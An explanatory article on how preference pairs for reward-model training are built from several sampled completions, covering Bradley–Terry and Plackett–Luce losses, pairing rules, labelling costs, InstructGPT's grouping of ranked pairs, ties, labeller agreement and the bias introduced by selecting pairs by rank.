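# Building preference pairs for reward models from several sampled completions

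## What is a preference pair, and why sample more than two completions?

A preference pair consists of two answers to the same prompt and a label that marks one of them as better. Developers of language models use these pairs to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number that is higher for answers people would tend to prefer. They use comparisons because most readers can pick the better of two answers, even though few of the qualities that make an answer good can be written as a formula. Reward models are part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides this procedure into three steps: train a language model to follow requests, collect preferences and train a reward model on them, then optimise the language model by reinforcement learning against the reward model's ratings. Developers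 also use reward models to filter training data and to pick the best of several answers when a language model is in use.

A completion is an answer sampled from a language model. In a preference pair, the better of two completions is labelled chosen and the other rejected. The labels come from a scorer, which may be a group of human labellers, an existing reward model or a language model instructed to act as judge. In the simplest arrangement, a developer samples two completions per prompt and uses the scorer to pick the better one. Other developers sample four, sixteen or even sixty-four, and then have to decide which completions in the candidate pool (the N completions for one prompt) to pair.

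### The Bradley–Terry loss

A label records only which completion won. To get from there to a number, reward-model training relies on a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, derives the modern version from a simple assumption: every item has a hidden strength p, a positive number, and a judge prefers item A to item B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Write each strength as the exponential of a reward, p = e^r, divide the top and bottom of the fraction by the strength of A, and the probability depends on nothing but the difference between the two rewards:

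P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. If a reward model gives A a reward of 1.2 and B a reward of 0.4, the difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.8)) ≈ 0.69. With these rewards, a judge should prefer A about 69% of the time.

The Bradley–Terry loss is the negative (natural) logarithm of the probability that the reward model gives to the label the scorer actually supplied:

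loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the scorer chose A, the loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37. If the scorer chose B, it is −log 0.31, or about 1.17. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to lower the average loss over all pairs, mainly by raising the rewards of chosen completions relative to rejected ones. The gradient of a pair's loss with respect to the reward difference has a magnitude of one minus the probability that the reward model already gives to the label. Here that is 0.31 for a label in favour of A and 0.69 for a label in favour of B. A pair that the reward model already orders correctly by a wide margin therefore hardly changes it (at a difference of 5, the magnitude is below 0.01), while a mistaken label has the most influence when the reward model gives the correct label a probability close to one. Both effects matter for any rule that selects pairs by how clear-cut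 they are.

Under this loss, rewards of 101.2 and 100.4 produce the same probability as 1.2 and 0.4, so training on pairs determines the differences between rewards within a prompt but not their absolute level. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) point out in *Poolwise* that one can add a different constant to each prompt's rewards without changing any comparison between completions of the same prompt. An answer with a reward of 1.2 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than an answer with a reward of 0.9 on another.

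### One prompt, four completions, six pairs

Take the prompt "Why do we see lightning before we hear thunder?" and four invented completions, which a scorer has rated out of ten.

| | Completion | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | Light travels far faster than sound. The flash reaches you almost at once, while the thunder needs about three seconds per kilometre. | 9 |
| B | Light is faster than sound. | 6 |
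| C | Light is fast, and lightning starts high up in the sky. | 5 |
| D | The thunder only forms once the lightning is over. | 2 |

A is right and explains itself, B is right but bare, C mixes a good reason with an irrelevant one, and D is wrong. Four completions make six possible pairs. Their score gaps (the difference between the scorer's two ratings) are 3 for A–B, 4 for A–C, 7 for A–D, 1 for B–C, 4 for B–D and 3 for C–D, with the chosen completion written first. The common pairing rules keep very different parts of this set:

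| Rule | Pairs kept here | Average score gap | Pairs from a pool of N |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | A–B, A–C, A–D, B–C, B–D, C–D | 3.7 | N(N − 1)/2 |
| Neighbours in the ranking | A–B, B–C, C–D | 2.3 | N − 1 |
| Best-versus-worst | A–D | 7 | 1 |
| Best-versus-random | A–B, A–C or A–D, with equal chances | 4.7 | 1 |
| Score gap of at least 4 | A–C, A–D, B–D | 5 | anywhere from none to all |
| Random pair | any one of the six, with equal chances | 3.7 | 1 |

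Each of these rules has a plausible use. InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, learned from all the pairs in its labellers' rankings. The UltraFeedback dataset has four completions per prompt, rated by GPT-4, and a common recipe for it is best-versus-random, which pairs the highest-rated completion with one of the other three. In *West-of-N*, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on best-versus-worst pairs from pools of up to 64 completions. They compared these with random pairs, for which they sampled two completions and used an existing preference model to label which was better.

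Every row of the table uses the same loss, but the rows differ in which comparisons the reward model trains on and how often. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove that if the scorer never errs, best-versus-random and best-versus-worst share one training objective and differ only in how often each pair of completions appears. In the example, B and C never appear under best-versus-worst.

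Two completions make only one pair, so choosing the best and worst, neighbours in the ranking, or a random pair gives the same result, and the developer can only decide whether to discard it for too small a gap. Sampling more completions gives the developer either more pairs or a choice among them. A labeller who ranks four completions, A to D from best to worst, supplies six comparisons after reading the prompt once. Keeping only the pair A and D discards five of those comparisons but leaves a label that is less likely to be wrong, because a hurried labeller may well swap B and C but would seldom put D above A.

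### What the pairs cost

Using a pairing rule means paying to generate completions, judge them, and train the reward model on the resulting pairs. These three steps differ widely in cost.

Preference pairs cost more when humans judge them than when models do. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a family of reward models, puts the cost of a human-annotated pair at $0.10 to $0.70 and the annotation time at 10 seconds to 5 minutes. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) estimates $1.30 to $1.55 of labour per pair for a dataset of about 40,000 pairs. Long answers to hard questions take longer still. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took 419 seconds, or about seven minutes, to simply choose between two such answers. When models do the work, *Human or Synthetic?* estimates one to two cents per pair, which covers generating the completions with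 an 8-billion-parameter model and labelling them with a 32-billion-parameter one.

Training costs even less. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) reports that fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples took about an hour on a graphics processor that rents for $1.75 an hour. That is roughly $0.0002 per example, although the paper prints $0.00001. The figure gives only an order of magnitude for reward models, because the run trained a model to solve arithmetic problems and a reward model has to process two completions per pair. Even so, it is hundreds or thousands of times lower than the price of a human label.

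The cost of a rule depends on N and on the kind of scorer. A random pair needs two completions and one comparison. Best-versus-random with a pool of sixteen needs sixteen completions, and a scorer that can only compare two at a time needs fifteen comparisons to find the winner by knockout. (Pukdee and colleagues give log₂ N comparisons, or four, but that is the number of rounds in the tournament.) Finding the worst as well brings the total to 22 comparisons, and judging every pair takes 120. A scorer that rates each completion separately gives sixteen ratings whatever the rule, which makes large pools far more attractive when an existing reward model does the scoring.

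Sampling more completions per prompt can reduce the number of preference pairs needed without reducing the labelling work. Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on UltraFeedback prompts and found that 2,048 pairs from pools of sixteen completions gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs from pools of two. The large pools needed a quarter as many pairs but twice as many completions (32,768 against 16,384). The researchers recommend large pools when preference labels are scarce, and their experiment supports this if a label means one finished pair. But if a labeller has to find each pair by comparing two completions at a time, the large pools need about 30,700 comparisons and the small ones 8,192. The recommendation holds where picking the best of sixteen takes little more effort than picking the better of two, which the researchers suggest may be the case with images. It is much less obvious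 for long texts.

### Two tests of a reward model

Pair accuracy is the share of held-out pairs (those not used in training) in which the reward model gives the chosen completion the higher reward. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) counts a tie as half a success, so a reward model with no information scores 50 per cent.

In the other test, the tester samples N completions for a new prompt, and an independent judge assesses the one that the reward model scores highest. The judge is independent because a reward model will overrate its own picks. Pace and colleagues used pools of 64 and reported how often the pick beat an ordinary completion from the same language model, as judged by GPT-4 and by a preference model they had trained on separate human data. Where one completion in the pool is known to be correct, the tester can count how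 often the reward model picks it. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 1,865 prompts that mostly works this way. Most of its categories have one correct completion and three wrong ones, which lowers the score for guessing to 25 per cent.

Picking the best completion is a stricter test than ordering pairs because, as *RMGAP* (2026) notes, a single rival ranked too high makes the whole item wrong. A reward model that orders nine pairs in ten correctly would, if its errors were independent, place the correct completion above all three rivals only 73 per cent of the time. Two reward models can also have the same pair accuracy on the same pool but pick different completions. If one ranks the thunder completions A, C, B, D and another ranks them B, A, C, D, each orders five of the six pairs correctly (83 per cent), but the first picks the completion worth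 9 and the second picks the one worth 6.

In published comparisons the tests sometimes agree. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) compares three ways of training reward models on labels from a weaker model, and ranks them in the same order by pair accuracy and by picks from pools of four. Pace and colleagues found that the tests disagreed when they added best-versus-random pairs to human-labelled pairs of summaries. The reward model's pair accuracy fell from 70.9 to 69.5 per cent, while the win rate of its picks rose from 85.2 to 87.0 per cent. These changes are small, but they probably arose because the held-out pairs contained summaries from other models, whereas the picks came from on-policy completions, meaning completions from the language model that the reward model was meant to train. The win rate is therefore more relevant for training that model.

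Neither test guarantees a good result from reinforcement learning. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark scores and the quality of picks from pools of sixteen. They then used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning. Those with benchmark scores between about 50 and 68 produced similarly good language models, except that results dropped sharply when the reward model and the language model had different origins or the reward model had trained on different prompts. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among the top reward models of its time, scores on the older RewardBench, a test of pair accuracy, correlated negatively with results after RLHF. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model with a perfect ranking always makes the best pick from a pool but can still be a worse guide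 for reinforcement learning than a less accurate one.

Much of the evidence on pairing rules comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced. DPO applies the Bradley–Terry loss to the same pairs without a separate reward model. Its reward is a multiple of the log of the ratio between the completion's probability under the language model being trained and its probability under the starting version. Results from DPO are only indirect evidence about reward models, because the reward inside a DPO-trained model generalises differently. Razin and colleagues found that it depends more on a completion's particular words and often ranks paraphrases and translations less accurately. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) found that it consistently did worse than a separately trained reward model.

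## How do human rankings of several completions become training data?

In some of the first experiments with reward models for language, OpenAI researchers asked labellers to pick the best of four completions in 2019 and, by 2022, to rank up to nine.

### Choosing the best of four

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-2 on two writing tasks and two summarising tasks. In one of the writing tasks, labellers read a book excerpt and four possible continuations. They were told to choose the "most positive and happy" continuation and to avoid anything sexually explicit or offensive. They did not rank the other three. The researchers offered four options so that labellers would consider more completions for each excerpt they read. About 5,000 choices were enough for each writing task, while the summarising tasks used up to 60,000.

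A choice among four needs a loss that compares four rewards at once:

loss = −log( e^r(chosen) / (e^r(1) + e^r(2) + e^r(3) + e^r(4)) )

The fraction is the probability that the reward model assigns to the labeller's choice. Ziegler and colleagues omit the formula's minus sign, evidently by mistake, since minimising it in that form would make the labellers' choices less likely. With two completions, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry loss. It is also the first step of the Plackett–Luce model, which covers whole rankings.

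Suppose a reward model gives the four thunder completions A, B, C and D rewards of 1.2, 0.4, 0.1 and −0.9. The probability that the labeller will pick A as the best is then about 0.53, and the loss is 0.64 if they do. The gradient pushes A's reward up with a strength of 0.47 and pushes the others down with strengths of 0.24, 0.17 and 0.06, so B, which has the next highest reward, falls most. The label gives the reward model no information about how B, C and D compare with each other. A full ranking would identify one of the 24 possible orders, but picking only the best leaves six possible.

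Ziegler and colleagues first asked for ratings from 1 to 10, which can carry more information than a choice. They gave this up because they found it hard to judge labellers' work. Two good labellers often used the scale differently, and when most scores were 7 or 8, a careless labeller could pass the quality checks with a simple strategy. Scores also drifted during training as labellers got used to the language model's changing output.

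### InstructGPT's rankings

In OpenAI's next large project on summaries, Stiennon and colleagues (2020) trained the reward model on comparisons between two completions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) returned to larger pools for InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. To collect comparisons faster, they asked labellers to rank four to nine completions of each prompt. Most of the completions came from models fine-tuned on human-written demonstrations, and some came from models that had already gone through reinforcement learning.

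About 40 contractors labelled the completions. A contractor first rated each completion from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it failed to follow the instruction or gave harmful advice. The contractor then ranked all the completions, and the reward model was trained only on these rankings.

The training set had 33,207 prompts, 26,584 from customers and 6,623 from the labellers. A ranking of four completions gives six pairs and a ranking of nine gives 36, so the set must have held between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs before ties were removed. Ouyang and colleagues say only that there were about ten times as many pairs as prompts.

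### Why shuffled pairs caused overfitting

When Ouyang and colleagues treated each of these pairs as a separate training example and shuffled them all into one dataset, the reward model overfit in a single epoch (one pass through the data). It fitted the training labels at the expense of its predictions on new ones.

They attribute the overfitting to repetition. In a ranking of N completions, each completion belongs to N − 1 pairs. Shuffling scatters these pairs through the dataset, so the same text can contribute to N − 1 separate updates of the reward model's parameters. For nine completions, one pass through the pairs therefore resembles eight passes through the texts. Reward models were already known to overfit after very little repetition. Ziegler and colleagues, for example, had also stopped after one epoch to avoid it.

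In the thunder example, an update on A–B may teach the reward model to recognise A's particular wording as a winner. The model can then get A–C and A–D right without having learned what makes an explanation good. The labels are also correlated, because they all come from one person's reading of one prompt. If a labeller misreads the worst of nine completions and puts it first, that mistake mislabels eight pairs.

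Thirty-six pairs from one ranking also hold much less information than 36 pairs from separate prompts. Nine completions have 362,880 possible orders, and a labeller who compares two at a time needs at least 19 comparisons to be sure of finding the right one. The other 17 pairs follow by transitivity. If A beats B and B beats C, the ranking puts A above C even if the labeller never compared them.

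Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, offer a different explanation for overfitting after one epoch. In their example, one answer has a true reward of 1 and two others have a true reward of 0. Labellers compare the first and second answers a thousand times but the first and third only once. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the third answer has a 27 per cent chance of winning that single comparison. If it wins, training can keep reducing the loss by raising the third answer's reward further above the first's, without limit, and the reward model ends up scoring the third answer above the first, which is better. Zhu and colleagues propose replacing the fixed labels with probabilities and moving these towards the reward model's own predictions after each epoch, so that a pair with very few comparisons loses most of its influence.

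The two explanations are compatible. A strict ranking has the same weakness as the single comparison: doubling all the rewards always lowers the loss on every correctly ordered pair, so the rewards can grow without limit. Repetition gives training more opportunities to scale up the rewards. Ouyang and colleagues found that several epochs still caused rapid overfitting after they changed how they grouped the pairs, which suggests that shuffling made the overfitting start earlier but was not its only cause. However, Zhu and colleagues derive their theory for a small table of separate answers. In a neural network, training on one text also affects the rewards for similar texts, so a completion that appears in only one pair is less isolated than their third answer.

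### Keeping a prompt's pairs together

Ouyang and colleagues solved the problem by making all the pairs from one prompt a single element of a training batch (the set of examples behind one parameter update). The reward model computes a reward for each of the N completions once. The training program then takes all the differences between these rewards, averages the pair losses and updates the parameters:

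loss for one prompt = −(2 / (N(N − 1))) × Σ log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Here x is the prompt, and the sum runs over all pairs in which the labeller ranked completion y_w above completion y_l. The loss for a batch is the average over its prompts.

If the reward model starts with equal rewards for A, B, C and D, each of the six pairs pushes its winner up and its loser down by 0.5 / 6, or about 0.083. A wins three pairs, so its net push is +0.25. B wins two and loses one, which gives it +0.083, while C gets −0.083 and D gets −0.25. If the pairs are shuffled, one update might push B down for losing to A, and another, thousands of examples later, might push it up for beating C. Grouping the pairs combines these pushes into a single update, so each completion contributes to only one update per epoch.

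Grouping also saves computation. For N completions, Ouyang and colleagues count N forward passes (runs of the reward model over a text) with grouping and N(N − 1)/2 if each pair is processed separately. For nine completions, that is nine passes against 36. Their count treats a pair as one pass, but a pair contains two texts, so processing the pairs separately would take 72 passes. Grouping therefore reduces the number of passes by a factor of N − 1.

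| Completions ranked | Pairs | Pairs containing each completion | Texts processed, pairs separate | Texts processed, pairs grouped | Weight of each pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 12 | 4 | 1/6 |
| 6 | 15 | 5 | 30 | 6 | 1/15 |
| 9 | 36 | 8 | 72 | 9 | 1/36 |

The last column shows the effect of dividing by the number of pairs. Without the division, a prompt with nine completions would count six times as much as a prompt with four, because it yields six times as many pairs. Lambert gives this imbalance, along with overfitting, as a reason for the averaging. Grouping and division can be used separately. A developer could shuffle the pairs and still weight them by 1/6 or 1/36, which would balance the prompts but leave the repetition. Grouping the pairs without dividing would remove the repetition but leave the prompts unbalanced.

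Weighting every prompt equally gives a ranking of nine completions the same influence on training as a ranking of four, although the longer ranking takes the labeller more time and contains about four times as much information (18.5 bits against 4.6, if all orders are equally likely beforehand). Weighting every pair equally would overstate the difference, giving the longer ranking six times the influence (36 pairs against 6).

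Ouyang and colleagues trained for one epoch on batches of 64 prompts, with up to 2,304 pairs per batch. They report "much improved validation accuracy and log loss" compared with shuffling, but give no figures. They changed grouping and weighting together, so the contribution of each is unknown. Their explanation in terms of repeated texts fits what happened with further epochs, but a developer who adopts only the grouping or only the weighting might not get the same benefit.

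### What a ranking costs the labeller

The argument for ranking several completions is that it yields more pairs for the time a labeller spends reading. Suppose it takes 60 seconds to read a prompt, 30 to read a completion and 10 to compare two completions already read. Two completions then take 130 seconds and give one pair. Four need up to five comparisons to sort, so they take up to 230 seconds and give six pairs, or 38 seconds per pair. Nine take 520 seconds and give 36 pairs, or 14 seconds per pair. With these invented figures, a labeller produces pairs about nine times as fast with nine completions as with two. The gain in information is about half that, because many of the 36 pairs can be inferred from others. The labeller spends 28 seconds per bit with nine completions and 130 with two.

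The calculation assumes that the labeller remembers every completion and stays equally careful throughout. That is easier with four short continuations than with nine long answers. In the InstructGPT procedure, contractors also rated each completion and answered the yes-or-no questions before ranking, which added work that grew with the number of completions.

Published label counts leave out part of the cost. In the 2019 experiments, Scale AI supplied the labellers, mixed in test questions with known answers, and removed people who did badly on them. Ziegler and colleagues did not train on the test answers or the removed labellers' work, and they note that in a short project this unused data can easily cost more than the labels that remain.

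Pressure to work quickly can also change what a label measures. The summarising models of 2019 learned to copy whole sentences from the source, and labellers preferred the copied summaries to human-written ones for 96 per cent of Reddit posts and 84 per cent of news articles. The instructions penalised inaccuracy but did not mention copying. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labellers only checked whether a summary was copied, which is a fast way to make sure it is accurate. Ranking more completions per prompt would not correct this habit, and it would affect more pairs.

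### Ties

Labellers in Ziegler et al. (2019) had to pick one of four completions even when two seemed equally good. The InstructGPT interface encouraged labellers to give completions of similar quality the same rank, and Ouyang and colleagues dropped the tied pairs from training. If a labeller ranks four completions and ties two of them, five of the six pairs remain. If nine completions fall into three tied groups of three, 27 of the 36 pairs remain.

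Dropping ties removes the pairs for which a forced label would be closest to random. It also discards the labeller's judgement that the two completions are about equally good, and without that judgement the reward model may learn a large difference between them. To keep this information, a developer could include each tied pair in both directions at half weight, which gives the lowest loss when the two rewards are equal. If ties are dropped, the weighting can divide by all of a prompt's pairs or only by those that remain. Dividing by all of them makes a prompt with many ties count for less.

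### How far labellers agree

In the 2019 project, two labellers who saw the same four completions chose the same one 38 per cent of the time for happy continuations and 46 per cent for summaries of Reddit posts. Random choices would match 25 per cent of the time. (These figures come from an appendix table. The main text gives them as the agreement between authors and labellers, which the table lists as 44 and 38 per cent.) The authors agreed with one another on about 61 per cent of choices, so the task itself caused much of the disagreement, and careful labellers would not have removed that part.

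Ouyang and colleagues report that the labellers who produced their training data agreed with each other 72.6 per cent of the time. This figure seems to refer to pairs, since they compare it with 73 per cent agreement between researchers in the 2020 summarising project. Chance agreement on pairs is 50 per cent, so the figure is not directly comparable with agreement on four-way choices. As a share of the distance from chance to perfect agreement, the InstructGPT labellers score 45 per cent, the 2019 labellers 17 and 28 per cent, and the 2019 researchers about 48 per cent. The tasks differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that InstructGPT's labels were considerably more consistent than those of the 2019 project.

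The contractors for InstructGPT had passed a screening test that included agreement with researchers' rankings. A second group, which was not screened and produced no training data, agreed with each other slightly more often than the screened contractors did, at 77.3 per cent. Screening therefore did not make the group more consistent, though it may have improved other qualities the researchers wanted, such as sensitivity to harmful text.

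Agreement of 72.6 per cent means that two labellers who each rank nine completions would order about ten of the 36 pairs differently. If both are aiming for the same true order and make independent mistakes at the same rate, each orders about 84 per cent of pairs correctly. The mistakes are probably more common among similar completions, which are the hardest to order. When a reward model is trained on all pairs, the loss gives doubtful and clear comparisons within a prompt equal weight.

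The reward models predicted a labeller's choice about as well as another labeller would have. Ouyang and colleagues divided labellers into five groups, trained reward models on the preferences of four, and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the preferred completion in 69.6 per cent of pairs from the group left out and 72.4 per cent of pairs from the groups used in training.

### Rankings and two-way choices in 2025 and 2026

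Some researchers still collect rankings. In *RoleRMBench & RoleRM*, Ding, Feng and colleagues (2025) built a reward model for role play, in which a chatbot speaks as a given character. They generated five completions for each turn of a conversation, had trained annotators rank them by overall impression, and then split the rankings into pairs. They chose rankings over scores because annotators differ in how they score subjective qualities such as tone and engagement. Ziegler and colleagues had abandoned ratings for a similar reason. For the test set, Ding and colleagues instead had three annotators judge each two-way comparison and settled disagreements by majority vote.

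Choices between two completions appear to be more common. Lambert describes a graded scale as the usual way to collect preferences in the September 2026 edition of his textbook, and both of his examples ask which of two completions is better and by how much. Most of his examples of interfaces for text also show two completions at a time: an early labelling tool from Anthropic, a ChatGPT screen that asks the user to choose between two replies, and the public comparison site Arena, which also allows a tie. A demo from the Allen Institute for AI instead asks for a thumbs up or down on a single reply. The annotators in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) chose between two answers. Image generators are an exception. Midjourney shows the user several images for each prompt, and Lambert says such companies train on which one the user selects. Ziegler and colleagues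 asked much the same question about text.

Long conversations may help explain the preference for comparing only two replies. When a labeller judges every reply, the conversation normally continues from the chosen one, so the labeller has to decide before writing the next message. Ranking nine replies at each turn would make this very slow. Ordinary chatbot users are also more likely to answer a quick question than to sort a list. Lambert does not give these reasons himself.

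It is uncertain whether the large developers have given up rankings. Lambert calls best practices in industry opaque, and the interfaces he shows are only examples. Human labels are expensive. Lambert puts them at $1 or more each in 2026, and sometimes above $10 per prompt. These prices give developers a reason to have models label large pools and reserve people for fewer, harder comparisons. Lambert cites studies in which researchers sent a set of challenging cases to people and most of the data to a model.

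## Which pairs from a ranking should be kept?

A ranking of five completions contains ten pairs. A developer can train on all ten, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, or on a selection. Keeping only pairs of neighbours in the ranking leaves four, mostly between completions of similar quality. Keeping every pair that involves the best or the worst completion leaves seven. The labelling cost is the same in each case, so the choice depends on how well a reward model learns from each set. Working that out requires a model of how labellers rank completions and how they make mistakes.

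### The Plackett–Luce model

In the Plackett–Luce model, a ranking is a series of choices. The labeller picks the best of all the completions, then the best of those that remain, and so on until one is left. Each completion has a weight e^r, where r is its reward, and the labeller picks it with a probability equal to its weight divided by the total weight of the completions still available. Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, write out the case of four items:

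P(a > b > c > d) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b) + e^r(c) + e^r(d)) × e^r(b) / (e^r(b) + e^r(c) + e^r(d)) × e^r(c) / (e^r(c) + e^r(d))

The first factor is the formula that Ziegler and colleagues used for choices among four completions, and the last is the Bradley–Terry probability for two completions. The negative logarithm of the product is a training loss for complete rankings, with one term per choice.

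Khetan and Oh also describe an equivalent process, in which the labeller forms one noisy impression of each completion, equal to its reward plus a random Gumbel error, and sorts the completions by these impressions. Pairs from one ranking are not independent, because each completion's error affects all its comparisons. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) gets independent comparisons by using each item in at most one pair. With nine completions, this keeps four of the 36 pairs.

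The model relies on Luce's choice axiom, which holds that the presence or absence of other objects does not affect the selection of one object over another (*A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model*, 2023). Language models often produce near-duplicates, which break this rule. Suppose a labeller prefers A to B two times out of three, and the pool also contains a paraphrase of A. The model predicts that the labeller will pick A as the best 40 per cent of the time, the paraphrase 40 per cent and B 20 per cent. But a labeller who sees no difference between A and its paraphrase would pick each of the three about a third of the time. These first choices alone would make A and B look equally good, even though direct comparisons between them would still favour A by two to one.

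### Fitting whole rankings or all their pairs

In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) compare splitting each ranking into pairs, as InstructGPT does, with fitting the whole ranking using the Plackett–Luce loss. They prove that both estimates converge to the true reward as the number of rankings grows, but that fitting whole rankings is asymptotically more efficient, meaning that with enough data its estimates vary less around the true reward.

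The proof assumes that the true reward is linear, r = θ · φ(x, y), where φ turns a prompt x and a completion y into a list of known, fixed numbers and training finds only the weights θ. This corresponds to freezing a language model and training a new last layer. Zhu and colleagues point out that OpenAI trained more than the last layer for InstructGPT, so the theorems do not cover that case exactly. They also assume that rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model and that each ranking contains only a few completions, because people find it hard to compare many. They cite advice to ask for preferences over no more than seven options, but the longest InstructGPT rankings contain nine.

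The loss of efficiency from splitting a ranking into pairs is modest. If N completions are equally good and each has its own free reward, the variance with pairs exceeds the variance with whole rankings by a factor of

4(N + 1)(N − H) / (3N(N − 1)), where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N

This gives 1.06 for four completions and 1.14 for nine, and the factor never exceeds 4/3. A developer who splits rankings of nine into pairs would need about 14% more rankings for the same precision. Zhu and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with 10 to 500 rankings and three random features per completion. Errors shrank with more data for both methods, but using whole rankings gave smaller errors than splitting them into pairs, and the difference was larger for nine completions than for four. The simulated rankings came from the Plackett–Luce model, which favours the whole-ranking method because it is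 built on that model.

The theory does not settle which method is better when the number of rankings is limited. The error bound that Zhu and colleagues prove for whole rankings contains an extra factor of N², or 81 for nine completions. They believe this factor comes from a loose proof rather than a real weakness. Neither method solves the problem of completions that the data barely cover. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four possible answers in which the answer with the highest fitted reward falls short of the best one by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons there are.

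### How selection by rank biases the estimate

Splitting a ranking into all its pairs reduces precision somewhat, but more data can make up for that. Keeping only some of the pairs can introduce a bias that remains however much data is added.

Take three items, a, b and c, with weights 4, 2 and 1. The true probability that a beats b is 4/(4 + 2) = 0.667. Under the Plackett–Luce model, the six possible rankings have these probabilities:

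| Ranking | Probability | Winner of a–b | Positions of a and b |
|---|---|---|---|
| a > b > c | 4/7 × 2/3 = 0.381 | a | neighbours |
| a > c > b | 4/7 × 1/3 = 0.190 | a | first and last |
| b > a > c | 2/7 × 4/5 = 0.229 | b | neighbours |
| b > c > a | 2/7 × 1/5 = 0.057 | b | first and last |
| c > a > b | 1/7 × 4/6 = 0.095 | a | neighbours |
| c > b > a | 1/7 × 2/6 = 0.048 | b | neighbours |

Item a ranks above b in three of these rankings, whose probabilities add up to 0.667, so using every pair gives the right answer. If the developer keeps only pairs of neighbours, a and b form a pair in four rankings with a total probability of 0.7524. Item a ranks above b in two of them, with a total probability of 0.4762, so the estimate is 0.4762/0.7524, or about 0.633. If the developer keeps only the first and last items, a and b form a pair in two rankings with a total probability of 0.2476. The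 one with a first has probability 0.1905, so the estimate is 0.1905/0.2476, or about 0.769.

The bias arises because the position of c decides whether the pair is kept, and c's position depends on which of a and b came first. If a comes first, the pair is first-and-last only if c beats b, which happens one time in three. If b comes first, c has to beat a, which happens one time in five. Keeping first-and-last pairs therefore keeps a's wins more often than b's, and raises the odds in favour of a from 2 to 2 × (1/3)/(1/5) = 3.3. Keeping neighbours has the opposite effect. If a comes first, the pair is kept only if b beats c (two times in three), but if b comes first, it is kept if a beats c (four times in five).

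*Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data* (2017) separates the process that produces a full ranking from the process that determines which part of it the analyst observes. The Bradley–Terry loss does not model the second process, so it treats a pair picked for its positions in the ranking the same as a pair chosen before anyone saw the labels.

A reward model has to fit the three pairs with a single set of rewards. With unlimited neighbour pairs, the best fit has weights of about 2.9, 1.8 and 1, which are compressed compared with the true 4, 2 and 1. First-and-last pairs give stretched weights of 8, 2.4 and 1. Both fits put the items in the right order, so a test of pair accuracy on these items would not detect the bias. The bias would still change how strongly the reward model favours one completion over another, which affects reinforcement learning.

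Selection by rank also changes the share of labels that are wrong. In the example, the better item wins in 67% of neighbour pairs, 71% of all pairs and 80% of first-and-last pairs. The first-and-last pairs therefore have the largest bias but the lowest share of wrong labels. If the rankings contained no errors, a would beat b in every pair under every rule, and selection could not distort the label frequencies. Pukdee and colleagues' proof about best-versus-random and best-versus-worst assumes such error-free rankings.

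Larger pools make most of the biases worse. The last column of this table adds two more items with a weight of 1, which leaves the true probability at 0.667.

| Pairs kept | Estimate that a beats b, three items | Estimate that a beats b, five items |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Best with every other item | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Neighbours only | 0.633 | 0.594 |
| Worst with every other item | 0.732 | 0.823 |
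| Best with worst only | 0.769 | 0.875 |
| Best and worst, each with every other item | 0.667 | 0.677 |

With three items, the set in the last row contains all the pairs. With five, it leaves out the three pairs among the middle ranks, but the estimate is only 0.01 too high. That is much less biased than the estimate from a single best-versus-worst pair, even though both choices emphasise the extremes.

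### The general rule

Statisticians call splitting a ranking into pairs "rank-breaking". In *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation*, Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues (2013) worked out which ways of breaking full rankings are consistent under the Plackett–Luce model, meaning that the estimate approaches the true value as the number of rankings grows. They wanted a faster way to fit the model than the classical method, and their algorithms were significantly faster.

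The resulting condition, as Khetan and Oh state it, is that a rule that compares the item at some position with any lower item must compare it with every lower item. This follows from how the model builds a ranking in rounds. The winner of each round has beaten every item still available, and the odds that a wins that round rather than b are always the ratio of their weights. Comparing the winner with all the remaining items preserves this ratio, but if only some are chosen, based on where they finished, the comparisons also depend on the results of later rounds.

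In *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models* (2018), position-k breaking is the set of pairs between the item at position k and each item below it. Any combination of these sets meets the condition, including all pairs together or only the pairs between the best item and each of the others. *Stop Relying on No-Choice and Do not Repeat the Moves* (2024) converts a single choice of a from a, b and c into the pairs a > b and a > c. Each choice among four completions that Ziegler and colleagues collected could also have supplied three valid pairs this way.

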